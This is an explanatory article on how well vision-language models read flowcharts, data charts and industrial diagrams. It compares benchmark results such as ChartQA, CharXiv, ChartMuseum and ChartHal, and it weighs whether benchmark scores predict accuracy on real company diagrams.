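A high attribution score doesn't show that the model used the picture. FlowPathAgent receives the finished answer and has no access to how the model produced it. If one model followed the arrows to "Lock account" and another guessed it without seeing the chart, FlowPathAgent would mark the same boxes for both. The marked boxes help a reader check the answer against the chart, but they aren't evidence of how either model reached it. A successful probe has a similar weakness, since it can find information that the model never used.

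A model's explanation is no more reliable as evidence that it used the picture, because it can cite an arrow that it hasn't seen. Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images they never supplied, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions commonly used in benchmarks raised the figure to 90–100% for most models.

Changing the part of the chart that a model cites would test its explanation. For example, if a model answers "Lock account" and says it relied on the "Yes" arrow from "Third attempt?", a tester could redirect that arrow to a new box, "Show hint", and leave "Lock account" elsewhere in the chart. The model was probably reading the arrow if its answer changes to "Show hint", but not if it still answers "Lock account", regardless of which boxes its explanation names.

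## Do chart benchmarks show the same pattern?

A flowchart shows which boxes connect, while a data chart shows quantities. To read a data chart, a person compares the position, length or colour of a mark with a scale, so an answer can be nearly right, whereas an answer about which boxes an arrow connects is either right or wrong. VLMs read the words in a flowchart's boxes much better than the arrows between them. If data charts show the same pattern, models should read printed numbers better than the bars and lines themselves.

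### One bar chart, with and without numbers

A bar chart might show that the login system locked 12 accounts on Monday, 18 on Tuesday and 9 on Wednesday. Its vertical axis runs from 0 to 20, with a gridline every 5 units.

If the designer prints each number above its bar, a model can answer "How many more lockouts did Tuesday have than Monday?" by reading "18" and "12" and subtracting, even if all three bars are the same height. Without the numbers, the model has to judge that Tuesday's bar ends three fifths of the way from the 15 line to the 20 line. If it reads 17 instead of 18, it answers 5 instead of 6, so a 6% error in one bar becomes a 17% error in the answer. On an axis 200 pixels tall, that mistake is 10 pixels, less than half the height of one of Claude's 28-pixel blocks.

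"Which day had the most lockouts?" needs no numbers in either version, because Tuesday's bar is plainly the tallest.

Printed numbers are a somewhat different shortcut from the words in a flowchart, which only help a model guess the arrows. A model that reads a printed 18 has found the correct value and answered properly, but its answer is little evidence that it can read a value from the bar itself.

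### ChartQA and its successors

*ChartQA* was the standard test for several years, and three harder benchmarks followed. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) built *CharXiv* from figures in scientific preprints. *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) added dashboards, infographics and more kinds of question. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed *ChartMuseum* specifically to test visual reasoning.

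| Benchmark | Charts | Questions | People (%) | Best model at launch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (2022) | Bar, line and pie charts from Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD | 9,608 written by people, 23,111 generated from chart summaries | – | 51.8, a model trained for the task |
| CharXiv, descriptive (2024) | 2,323 from preprints in eight subjects | 9,292 on titles, labels, ticks and simple patterns | 92.1 | 84.5, GPT-4o |
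| CharXiv, reasoning (2024) | The same | 2,323 that combine several parts of a chart | 80.5 | 47.1, GPT-4o |
| ChartQAPro (2025) | 1,341, mostly from a web crawl | 1,948: reasoning, conversation, fact-checking, multiple choice and hypothetical | 85.0 | 55.8, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| ChartMuseum (2025) | 928 from 184 websites | 1,162 written by researchers without a language model's help | 93.0 | 63.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

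ChartQA's 51.8% came from a model with extra training on computer-drawn plots. Without that training, the best score was 45.5%. The model that scored 45.5% got about 91% on FigureQA, where a program makes both the charts and the questions. On ChartQA's real charts, it scored 61.4% on generated questions and 29.6% on human-written ones. Giving it the correct data table for each chart raised its overall score to 61.8%, which removed less than a third of its errors. GPT-4o also still made mistakes about flowcharts when it had a perfect text version.

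The human scores also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues suspect that grading errors and participants' slips lowered the 80.5% human score on CharXiv, so a model that beats it hasn't necessarily outdone a careful reader. ChartMuseum's 93% is the accuracy of the majority answer among three people on 100 questions, which cancels out many individual slips. ChartQAPro's 85.0% is the plain mean of five question types, but the models' totals weight each type by its number of questions. With the same weighting, people would score 83.9%, so the gap changes by only about a point. *ChartQA* gives no human score, but it reports that two crowdworkers who answered the same question agreed 78.6% of the time, even after the researchers allowed for typos and wording differences.

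### Which of them are near their ceiling?

By 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 90.5% on ChartQA. On CharXiv's reasoning questions, Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, as transcribed by Kellogg (2025), gives a score of 81.4%, just above the human score. Surge AI, the company behind the newer benchmark Chartography, says frontier models score around 90% on CharXiv and several score above 80% on ChartMuseum. It also says many of the remaining misses appear to be errors in the answer keys. Surge AI has an interest in presenting older tests as solved because it offers a replacement, but Gemini's score in late 2025 makes the CharXiv figure plausible. On CharXiv's descriptive questions, the results site Wizwand lists 98.3% for Kimi K2.5 in May 2026.

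Models therefore have little room left to improve on ChartQA and both parts of CharXiv. They have more room on ChartMuseum, though much less than in 2025. ChartQAPro isn't on Surge AI's list, and its launch scores are too old to describe current models.

AI companies have also started to replace these benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, includes none of the four among its multimodal tests and reports Chartography instead. The best model in Surge AI's own tests on Chartography scored only 45%.

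### Reading text or comparing shapes

A high ChartQA score can come largely from reading text. Tang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet copy out the text printed on each chart, along with colours, before it saw the question. The model then answered from this text alone. It scored 74.1% on ChartQA, compared with 87.4% when it saw the picture. On ChartMuseum, it scored 15.2% from the text and 61.3% with the picture.

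In this test, the model still sees the words in the picture, which a text-only baseline removes. An equivalent flowchart test would show a model the text in every box but none of the arrows, which would directly measure how often it can guess a connection.

ChartMuseum's annotators also sorted the questions by the kind of reasoning they call for. Some depend almost entirely on text, some are easiest to answer by looking at shapes, some allow either approach and some require both:

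| Questions in the test set | Number | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 123 | 87.8 | 88.6 | 65.9 |
| Either | 234 | 70.1 | 69.2 | 50.9 |
| Both | 133 | 64.7 | 55.6 | 45.1 |
| Visual | 510 | 53.3 | 50.6 | 31.8 |

People, unlike the models, did better on the visual questions than on the others. In the small human sample, they got 56 of 57 visual questions right (98%), which leaves 37 right out of the other 43 (86%). This suggests that the visual questions aren't harder for everyone.

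These scores are for 2024 and 2025 models. A model that now scores 80% overall must have improved on the visual questions, because even if it got every other question right, it would need 310 of the 510 visual ones, or 61%. If it got 90% of the others right, it would need about 70% of the visual ones. Neither figure rules out a remaining gap between text and visual questions.

Tang and colleagues examined 50 of Claude's wrong answers outside the text category and classed 16% as strategy errors, in which the model chose a poor method. Usually it tried to work out exact values that the question didn't require. On the lockout chart, this would mean estimating the values of all three bars to find the tallest, where a person would just look. Each estimate could introduce an error.

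### Changing the question or the data

Wang and colleagues took 174 questions from FigureQA, ChartQA and a similar dataset, and changed either the questions or the charts. One version kept the charts but used new questions that didn't follow the old templates. Another kept the question types but used charts from preprints. With the new questions, the score of SPHINX V2, an open model, fell from 63.2% to 28.7%. Most other open models' scores also dropped sharply, while those of proprietary models barely changed.

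If the new questions had been much harder, the proprietary models' scores should have dropped too. The open models had trained on the training sets of these same benchmarks, so it is more likely that they had learned a narrow style of chart and question. Training Qwen2.5-VL only on Mermaid flowcharts had a similarly narrow effect.

A stricter test keeps the question and the chart's design but changes the numbers. In the lockout chart, for example, Tuesday might fall to 7 and Wednesday rise to 16. *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to Chartography) applied this test to 440 questions from three benchmarks. A model rewrote each chart as plotting code, and people checked the difficult cases. A program then generated ten new versions of each chart with different data and computed the new answers.

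The researchers also redrew each chart with its original data, to see whether the redrawing itself caused any change. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of nine proprietary models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4:

| Source | Original chart | Redrawn, same data | Redrawn, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 91.6 | 92.2 | 88.6 |
| CharXiv | 59.2 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| ChartMuseum | 56.7 | 57.1 | 44.7 |

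On ChartMuseum, new data lowered the models' scores by 12 points, and results on charts redrawn with their original data show that redrawing didn't cause the drop. ChartQA scores fell by 3 points. CharXiv scores with new data were slightly higher than on the original charts, but redrawing had also made the charts cleaner and sharper. Compared with charts redrawn with their original data, new data lowered CharXiv accuracy by about 3 points.

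Models may fail on the altered ChartMuseum charts because they had memorised the originals, but the new data may also make the questions harder. People tend to publish a chart because it shows something clearly, and ChartMuseum's annotators generally wrote questions about that main message. Altering the data can make that message less clear. If Tuesday's bar dropped from 18 to 13, it would be only slightly taller than Monday's 12, and finding the tallest bar would take a closer look. Jiang and colleagues report that failures were most common when the new data called for a different line of visual reasoning, which fits this explanation. Testing people on the altered charts would show how much harder they are.

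Results on charts and diagrams can differ widely, as they did for GPT-5.4. It read two-class UML diagrams equally well whether the arrow was sensible or reversed, but its accuracy on the ChartMuseum questions fell from 70.4% to 55.4% when the charts were given new data. Changing a chart's numbers may also change the amount of visual work required, whereas reversing an arrow does not.

### Questions that the chart can't answer

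Unlike most benchmarks, *ChartHal* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) mostly rewards a model for declining to answer, because only 239 of its 1,062 questions have an answer in the chart. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the questions and answers for charts taken from CharXiv, and experts corrected them.

The rest fail in one of three ways. For the lockout chart, "How many accounts did the system lock on Sunday?" asks for information missing from the chart. "Why did lockouts fall on Tuesday?" contradicts the chart, because lockouts rose that day. A question about the price of coffee would be irrelevant.

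| Accuracy (%) | Answerable | Irrelevant | Missing | Contradictory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 50.6 | 65.1 | 69.8 | 19.1 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.6 | 36.8 | 52.6 | 49.5 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 70.7 | 20.8 | 29.1 | 19.5 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.9 | 8.2 | 16.0 | 9.1 | 27.0 |

For these four models, the order by total score is the reverse of the order on answerable questions. The mix of questions causes this, as it did with the two prompts for GPT-4V on FlowVQA. Unanswerable questions make up 77% of the set, so a program that replied "the chart doesn't show this" to everything would beat every model tested. The total is therefore a poor guide to which model to use, and the separate columns are much more informative.

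The low scores on contradictory questions are the most worrying, because someone who misremembers a chart may well ask one. GPT-5 accepted the false premise or made another error on about four in five of these questions. Some of the points lost on irrelevant questions probably matter less, since a model that answers from general knowledge may lose the point without misreading anything.

Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all 23 unanswerable questions about ProcVQA's process charts. The prompts, charts and models differ too much to say why these results are so much better, but weakness on unanswerable questions evidently varies between kinds of chart.

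### Crowded charts and longer reasoning

Charts, like flowcharts, were often harder for models when they had more elements, but not always. Tang and colleagues drew plots without text, so that models couldn't rely on it, and varied the number of distributions in each plot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on histograms fell steadily as the number rose from four to nine, while people's accuracy hardly changed. On CharXiv, proprietary models did 10–30% worse on descriptive questions when a figure had six or more subplots, but reasoning scores had no clear relation to the number of subplots. On ChartQAPro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on infographics (59.3%) and dashboards (57.4%) than on ordinary charts (54.6%), perhaps because infographics print more of their numbers.

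The models' trouble with arrows in flowcharts seems to be part of a wider difficulty with thin lines. A Sankey diagram, which shows flows between categories as bands of different widths, is halfway between a flowchart and a data chart. In one Chartography task, according to Surge AI, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed the three thinner ones beside it. *ChartAB* (Bansal, Soselia and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that VLMs struggled to extract the detailed structure of charts, which made it harder for them to compare charts.

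Longer reasoning seems to have helped much less with reading values than with following paths. Extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ChartMuseum score from 60.3% to 61.7%, and higher reasoning effort barely changed GPT-5's total score on ChartHal. On ChartQAPro, though, asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason step by step raised its score from 43.6% to 55.8%. Many ChartQAPro questions involve several calculations, which a model can do better when it writes them out.

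As on ProcVQA, reasoning seems to help a model combine values but not read them. Surge AI observes that longer reasoning often preserves a misreading instead of correcting it.

### When a model may crop, zoom and measure

Tools change this picture considerably. Chartography has 100 tasks on charts that professionals use, such as survival curves, wind roses and contour maps, and experts set an acceptable range for each answer. Anthropic ran it once with the picture alone and once with a cropping tool and a computer on which the model could run code:

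| Chartography, 2026 (%) | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6 | 86.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6 | 84.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6 | 83.0 |

Code lets a model replace visual estimation with arithmetic. Suppose the lockout chart's zero line is at pixel row 300, the 20 line is at row 100 and Tuesday's bar ends at row 120. The value is then

20 × (300 − 120) / (300 − 100) = 18

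The model still has to find the right bar and gridlines, but it no longer has to estimate distances visually. Graph tools helped GPT-4o with flowcharts in much the same way.

The score without tools is the closer measure of how well a model reads an image directly. The score with tools also reflects how well the model writes code, decides where to look and checks its work, and it is more relevant to someone who will use the model with those tools. Tools narrowed the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from 13 points to 3.

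Tools don't help on every benchmark. On GDP.pdf, a set of questions about professional documents, Fable 5.1 scored 85.4% without tools and 85.1% with them. Those tasks involve a lot of cross-referencing between text and tables, and measuring pixels helps little with that.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (November 2026) gives every model code execution and image tools. Its 161 tasks use scientific images, such as photographs of proteins separated in a gel, so it covers more than data charts. Each model attempts every task three times and gets credit only if all three answers are right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 103 tasks (64%), and GPT-6 Astra solved 101. With this many tasks, a score near 64% has a standard error of almost 4 points, so a two-task lead is weak evidence that Gemini is better.

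Models that solve a similar share of tasks at least once can differ when all three attempts must be correct. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Astra solved 63% every time and Kimi only 45%. Kimi's results therefore varied between attempts on roughly 30% of tasks, compared with about 12% for Astra.

More tool use didn't reliably bring better scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, but they scored 60% and 59%. A task about a gel shows how this can happen. The models had to find protein spot 22 and estimate its molecular weight from the scale at the side, and the right answer was 40–50 kilodaltons (kDa):

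- **GPT-6 Astra** enlarged the image once, looked at it and answered correctly in six turns.
- **Claude Sonnet 5.5** measured the scale, enhanced the contrast and calculated about 48.7 kDa for the spot. It also answered correctly, in 18 turns.
- **Grok 4.7** took 27 turns, viewed 20 images and answered 50–70 kDa.

Grok seems to have based its answer on the printed "22" and its arrow instead of the faint spot the arrow points to. Claude calculated that the label sits at about 53 kDa. Tools can correct measurement errors, but measuring the label's position more precisely would only have reinforced the wrong range.

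But the comparison between models can't show that extra tool calls are useless. Artificial Analysis finds that more intelligent models tend to make fewer calls, and a model with accurate visual perception has less need to measure. Sonnet 5.5 might have scored lower than 60% without its measurements. Testing this would require giving the same model the same tasks with different limits on the number of calls.

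## Do benchmark scores carry over to diagrams used at work?

Most flowcharts in benchmarks with exact answer keys are computer-generated, so they are clean and complete. A flowchart used at work may be a photocopy with crossing lines, company-specific symbols and arrows that continue on another page. Someone digitising a thousand such pages would want to know whether the model with the best benchmark score will also make the fewest mistakes on them.

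### The same two models on clean and industrial charts

The most direct evidence comes from Dou and colleagues, whose EdgeFlow method gives a model an outline image along with the original picture. In 2026 they tested two Qwen models on 40 FlowVQA charts and on 52 charts from requirements documents at Huawei, a Chinese technology company. The Huawei charts cover optical networks, data communications and electric vehicles, and the company's test engineers wrote the answer key. The scores are edge F1 in percent:

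| Model | FlowVQA, plain | FlowVQA, with outlines | Huawei, plain | Huawei, with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 88.9 | 90.4 | 48.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 91.2 | 91.1 | 36.3 | 46.3 |

Without the outlines, the two models were practically tied on FlowVQA, since a 2-point difference on 40 charts could easily be due to chance. On the Huawei charts, Qwen3-VL led by almost 13 points, or by 32 if every chart counts equally regardless of size. Huawei could not have used the FlowVQA scores to pick the better model for its own charts.

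The Huawei charts average 11 nodes and the FlowVQA charts 21, so size doesn't explain the drop. But the Huawei charts are noisier, partly from scanning and photocopying. Some lines cross without the small bump that shows which one passes over the other, and some symbols follow no standard. Even the engineers disagreed about 8 of the 52 charts.

Strict scoring probably widens the gap. An edge counts only if the model exactly copies the text of both boxes and any label on the arrow. The engineers wanted this because "PortA" and "PortB" can be different pieces of equipment. Qwen3-VL had a node F1 of 63.8 on the Huawei charts. If it had read every arrow correctly and had an independent 63.8% chance of getting each box right, its edge F1 would have been about 41 (0.638²), below the 48.9 it scored. Errors in the boxes alone could therefore account for the low edge scores, although Dou and colleagues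 conclude that these models read text well and mostly get the connections wrong.

### What the outline image adds

EdgeFlow makes the outlines with the Canny edge detector, a 1986 method that needs no training. Here "edge" means a sharp change in brightness, not an arrow. The detector blurs the picture slightly to reduce noise, measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, and thins each boundary to a narrow line. It then uses two thresholds to decide which pixels to keep. With thresholds of 100 and 200, it keeps pixels with a change above 200, drops those below 100, and keeps those in between only if they connect to a pixel above 200. This can preserve a faint stretch of an arrow while removing an isolated faint speck.

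The VLM receives both the original picture and the image of its outlines, then writes Mermaid code. The plain version leaves out the outlines and changes the prompt slightly. Dou and colleagues expected the outlines to compensate for thin lines being broken up when an image is split into patches, but on the Huawei charts they raised Qwen3-VL's node F1 by 17 points, as much as its edge F1. Letters have outlines too, so the second image may have helped the model read text. It may also have helped just because it showed the chart a second time. Sending the original picture twice would test this.

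The gain is less certain for Qwen3.5. Dou and colleagues tried six detector settings for each model and chose the best using the same 52 charts as in the final comparison. All six settings improved Qwen3-VL's results by at least 12 points. For Qwen3.5, five of the six gave a lower edge F1 than using no outlines, so a company with different charts might choose a setting that makes the results worse.

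Huawei's engineers need complete paths from start to end because each path becomes a product test. Qwen3-VL recovered 26% of the true paths with outlines, up from 16% without them, so the engineers would still have to find about three quarters of the paths themselves.

### Finding the arrowheads first

Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026), in *FlowExtract*, did without a VLM. They had 35 Dutch troubleshooting charts from a Philips factory and kept 7 for testing. Their system works in four steps:

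1. An object detector finds the boxes and diamonds, and treats each arrowhead as a separate object.
2. A text reader copies the words in each box and finds every "ja" (yes) and "nee" (no) beside the arrows.
3. For each arrowhead, a program takes the box nearest the tip as the target.
4. From the blunt end, the program follows line segments back until it reaches the source box.

On the login flowchart, the system would find the arrowhead touching "Lock account", follow its line back to "Third attempt?" and attach the nearby "Yes" to that line.

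FlowExtract had an F1 of 98.8 for nodes but only 66.7 for edges, with an edge precision of 85.5% and a recall of 54.6%. The paper attributes the low recall to missed arrowheads, since the detector found only 73.1% of them and each missed arrowhead means a missed edge. But 54.6% is only about three quarters of 73.1%, so about a quarter of the arrowheads it found led to no correct edge. At that rate, even perfect arrowhead detection would raise recall only to about 75%.

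The paper compares FlowExtract's result with those of two small open VLMs from 2024. Qwen2-VL 7B had an edge F1 of 10.7 and Pixtral 12B scored 1.5. The comparison is unfair. The VLM scores come from *Procedural Knowledge Extraction from Industrial Troubleshooting Guides Using Vision Language Models* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and Emmanouilidis, 2026), which used 12 guides from the manufacturer instead of the 7 test charts. FlowExtract had also trained on 25 of the factory's charts, and the VLMs had not.

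The scoring also differed. FlowExtract got credit for a box in the right position, but the VLMs had to reproduce the box's type and nearly all its text. With the prompt that gave its best edge score, Qwen2-VL found 41% of the boxes. If its box errors were independent, it could have recovered only about 17% of the connections (0.41²), even by reading every arrow correctly. It recovered 7.6%, so it also had trouble with the arrows.

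In about 40% of the guides, Qwen2-VL got stuck in a loop, listing the same box with a new number each time. For one guide it produced 15 correct boxes and 132 false ones. A benchmark average can hide this kind of failure, but a person digitising the guide would have to start again.

The guides were confidential, so the test excluded closed models. A factory with the same restriction can't use GPT-5.6, even if the model's high benchmark scores would carry over to the factory's diagrams.

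### What the test charts leave out

Benchmarks built from real diagrams often exclude poor images. *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* started with 726 diagrams after removing duplicates, then rejected 157 for low resolution and 64 for unreadable text, or 30% in total. Further filtering left 154 diagrams, which were used for 2,431 questions. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the 11 models tested, with 70.2%. That score gives little guidance to an engineer whose documents look like the rejected ones. FlowGen's simulated scans add poor image quality, but not unfamiliar symbols or missing information.

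The prompt in that architecture benchmark also gives models more help than most users would. It defines terms such as "entity" and "cluster" and sets rules for the answer. With the question alone, Gemini 3 Flash scored 49.3%, a drop of 21 points. Removing only the definitions or only the rules barely changed its score, so part of the drop may come from answers in a format the automatic scoring didn't accept.

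Specialised notations depend on small marks that ordinary flowcharts lack. *Structured Extraction from Business Process Diagrams Using Vision-Language Models* (Deka and Devereux, 2026) uses diagrams in Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a widely used standard. In BPMN, a solid arrow shows the order of steps and a dashed arrow shows a message between participants. In the login flowchart, a dashed arrow from "Lock account" to a customer would mean that the system notifies the customer. A model that read the arrow as solid would treat the customer's part as the next step.

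On the 51 test diagrams, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, had an F1 of 81% for the names of elements but 48% for the relations between them. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 74% on names but only 15% on relations. Deka and Devereux made clean images from the original BPMN files, so scanning can't explain the low relation scores. The diagrams came from training sessions, so they may also be tidier than the diagrams companies make for themselves.

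BPMN diagrams often leave decisions and events unlabelled. Deka and Devereux tried filling empty names with text from a separate text-reading program, but this lowered GPT-4.1's relation score from 48% to between 31% and 34%, probably because some of those elements had no label and the program gave them words from elsewhere in the diagram.

Of the 647 symbols in the Philips charts, 168 refer to a separate document and 24 are connectors to another page, so 30% of the symbols point to information outside the page they are on. FlowExtract doesn't follow these references. It could copy every page perfectly and still leave a technician with incomplete procedures, and edge F1 wouldn't reflect these gaps.

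### Parts lists and missing information

In a repair manual, a drawing marks each part with a number, and a separate table gives the part's name and order code. Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Enginuity*, collected 2,056 such drawings from US military manuals. They gave four models 494 of the drawings without the tables and asked them to list the parts. Depending on the model and prompt, the lists included 61% to 87% of the item numbers.

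Those figures overstate performance, because listing extra items does not lower the score. Three quarters of the drawings in the full collection have 30 parts or fewer. If the parts in each are numbered consecutively, a program that always printed the numbers from 1 to 30 would score 100% on these drawings without using the images. Wiring diagrams mostly lack such numbers, and average recall on them was only 62%.

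Descriptions of the parts scored between 3% and 18% for word overlap. These scores are low partly because the drawings don't contain the descriptions. A model could recognise a self-locking nut but couldn't get the manual's wording, "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE", from the drawing.

The choice of score also changes which model looks best. Qwen3-VL 32B and Claude Opus 4.7 tied at 86.5% for item numbers with their best prompts, but Claude scored about twice as high as Qwen on descriptions. When the models also received the tables and answered 60 expert questions, LLM judges gave them average scores of 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5, too close to rank reliably.

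### One wrong arrow against ten misspelled labels

All these scores count errors without asking what they would cost. Suppose two models copy the login flowchart. The first sends the "Yes" arrow from "Third attempt?" to "Enter password" instead of to "Lock account" and gets everything else right. The second connects every box correctly but misspells ten of the eleven labels, writing "Lock acount", for example:

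| | One wrong arrow | Ten misspelled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels right | 11 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Arrows joining the right boxes | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| All items right | 18 of 19 (95%) | 9 of 19 (47%) |
| Third wrong password locks the account | No | Yes |

The first copy's average accuracy is twice the second's. But a system built from the first copy would let a thief guess passwords indefinitely, while the second copy needs only its spelling corrected. The exact matching that Dou and colleagues used would favour the first copy even more, giving it an edge F1 of 87.5 and the second zero.

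Direction can matter just as much in maintenance. If a procedure has an arrow from "Switch off power" to "Open cover", reversing it tells the technician to open the machine while it is live. Labels aren't always harmless either, as "PortA" and "PortB" show. A better measure would estimate the expected harm from each possible error:

expected harm = chance of the error × chance that nobody notices × damage if nobody does

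Adding this up over all possible errors would give the expected harm for a whole chart. Average accuracy reflects only the first factor.

FlowExtract accepts low recall in return for high precision. Gil de Avalle and colleagues argue that a person checking an extracted chart will notice a missing arrow more easily than a wrong one that looks plausible, but they haven't yet tested this with the factory's staff. If the test charts have about as many edges as arrowheads (93), FlowExtract found about 51 edges, missed about 42 and added about 9 wrong ones. A checker would still have to compare all of the roughly 60 proposed edges with the picture to find the wrong ones.

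A program can catch some dangerous errors. In the first copy of the login flowchart, no arrow leads to "Lock account", so a simple check for unreachable boxes would flag it. But if a model swapped the "Yes" and "No" labels at "Third attempt?", the account would lock after the first wrong password, and such a check would miss the error because every box would still be reachable and every decision would still have two exits. FlowExtract assigned the right label, or correctly left it off, for 73.8% of the edges it detected, so label errors are a risk.

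Missing information can also cause errors that are hard to notice. When Kumar and colleagues asked models for the quantity of each part and the drawing didn't show it clearly, the models tended to write "1", which looks like an ordinary entry in a parts list. Kumar and colleagues warn that wrong quantities or part numbers could lead to wrong orders, faulty installation or accidents, and advise against using the models without human oversight.

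### Does a higher rank predict better work?

No published study seems to measure whether a model's benchmark rank correlates with its performance at work. Such a study might rank a dozen models on FlowVQA, have each digitise the same company's charts, and record the serious errors and the time people spend on corrections. The EdgeFlow comparison comes closest, but it covers only two models and measures accuracy, not how much work the engineers saved.

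Comparing how models rank on generated and real diagrams gives a rough indication of whether scores carry over. Guo and colleagues tested ten general-purpose VLMs on the generated diagrams of Knossos and the real diagrams of TopoBench-180. Calculated from the published edge scores, Spearman's rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) is 0.79 between Knossos and the network-style diagrams but only 0.47 for the web-style ones. With ten models, a correlation of 0.47 could easily arise by chance.

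GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 took the top two places on both Knossos and the web-style diagrams, so a large lead can carry over. Smaller differences carried over less reliably. GLM-4.6V-Flash, a small open model, ranked ninth of ten on Knossos but third on the web-style diagrams. These real diagrams are unusually clean, so the correlations may not hold for scanned pages from a factory.

A benchmark can therefore help a company draw up a shortlist of models, but the company needs to test them on a random sample of its own diagrams, including bad scans, before choosing one. The sample needs to be large. If a model makes no dangerous errors on 30 charts, it could still make them on as many as 10% of the company's charts, because a model with that error rate would get through 30 charts without one about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Ruling out a rate of 1% with similar confidence would take about 300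 charts with no dangerous errors.
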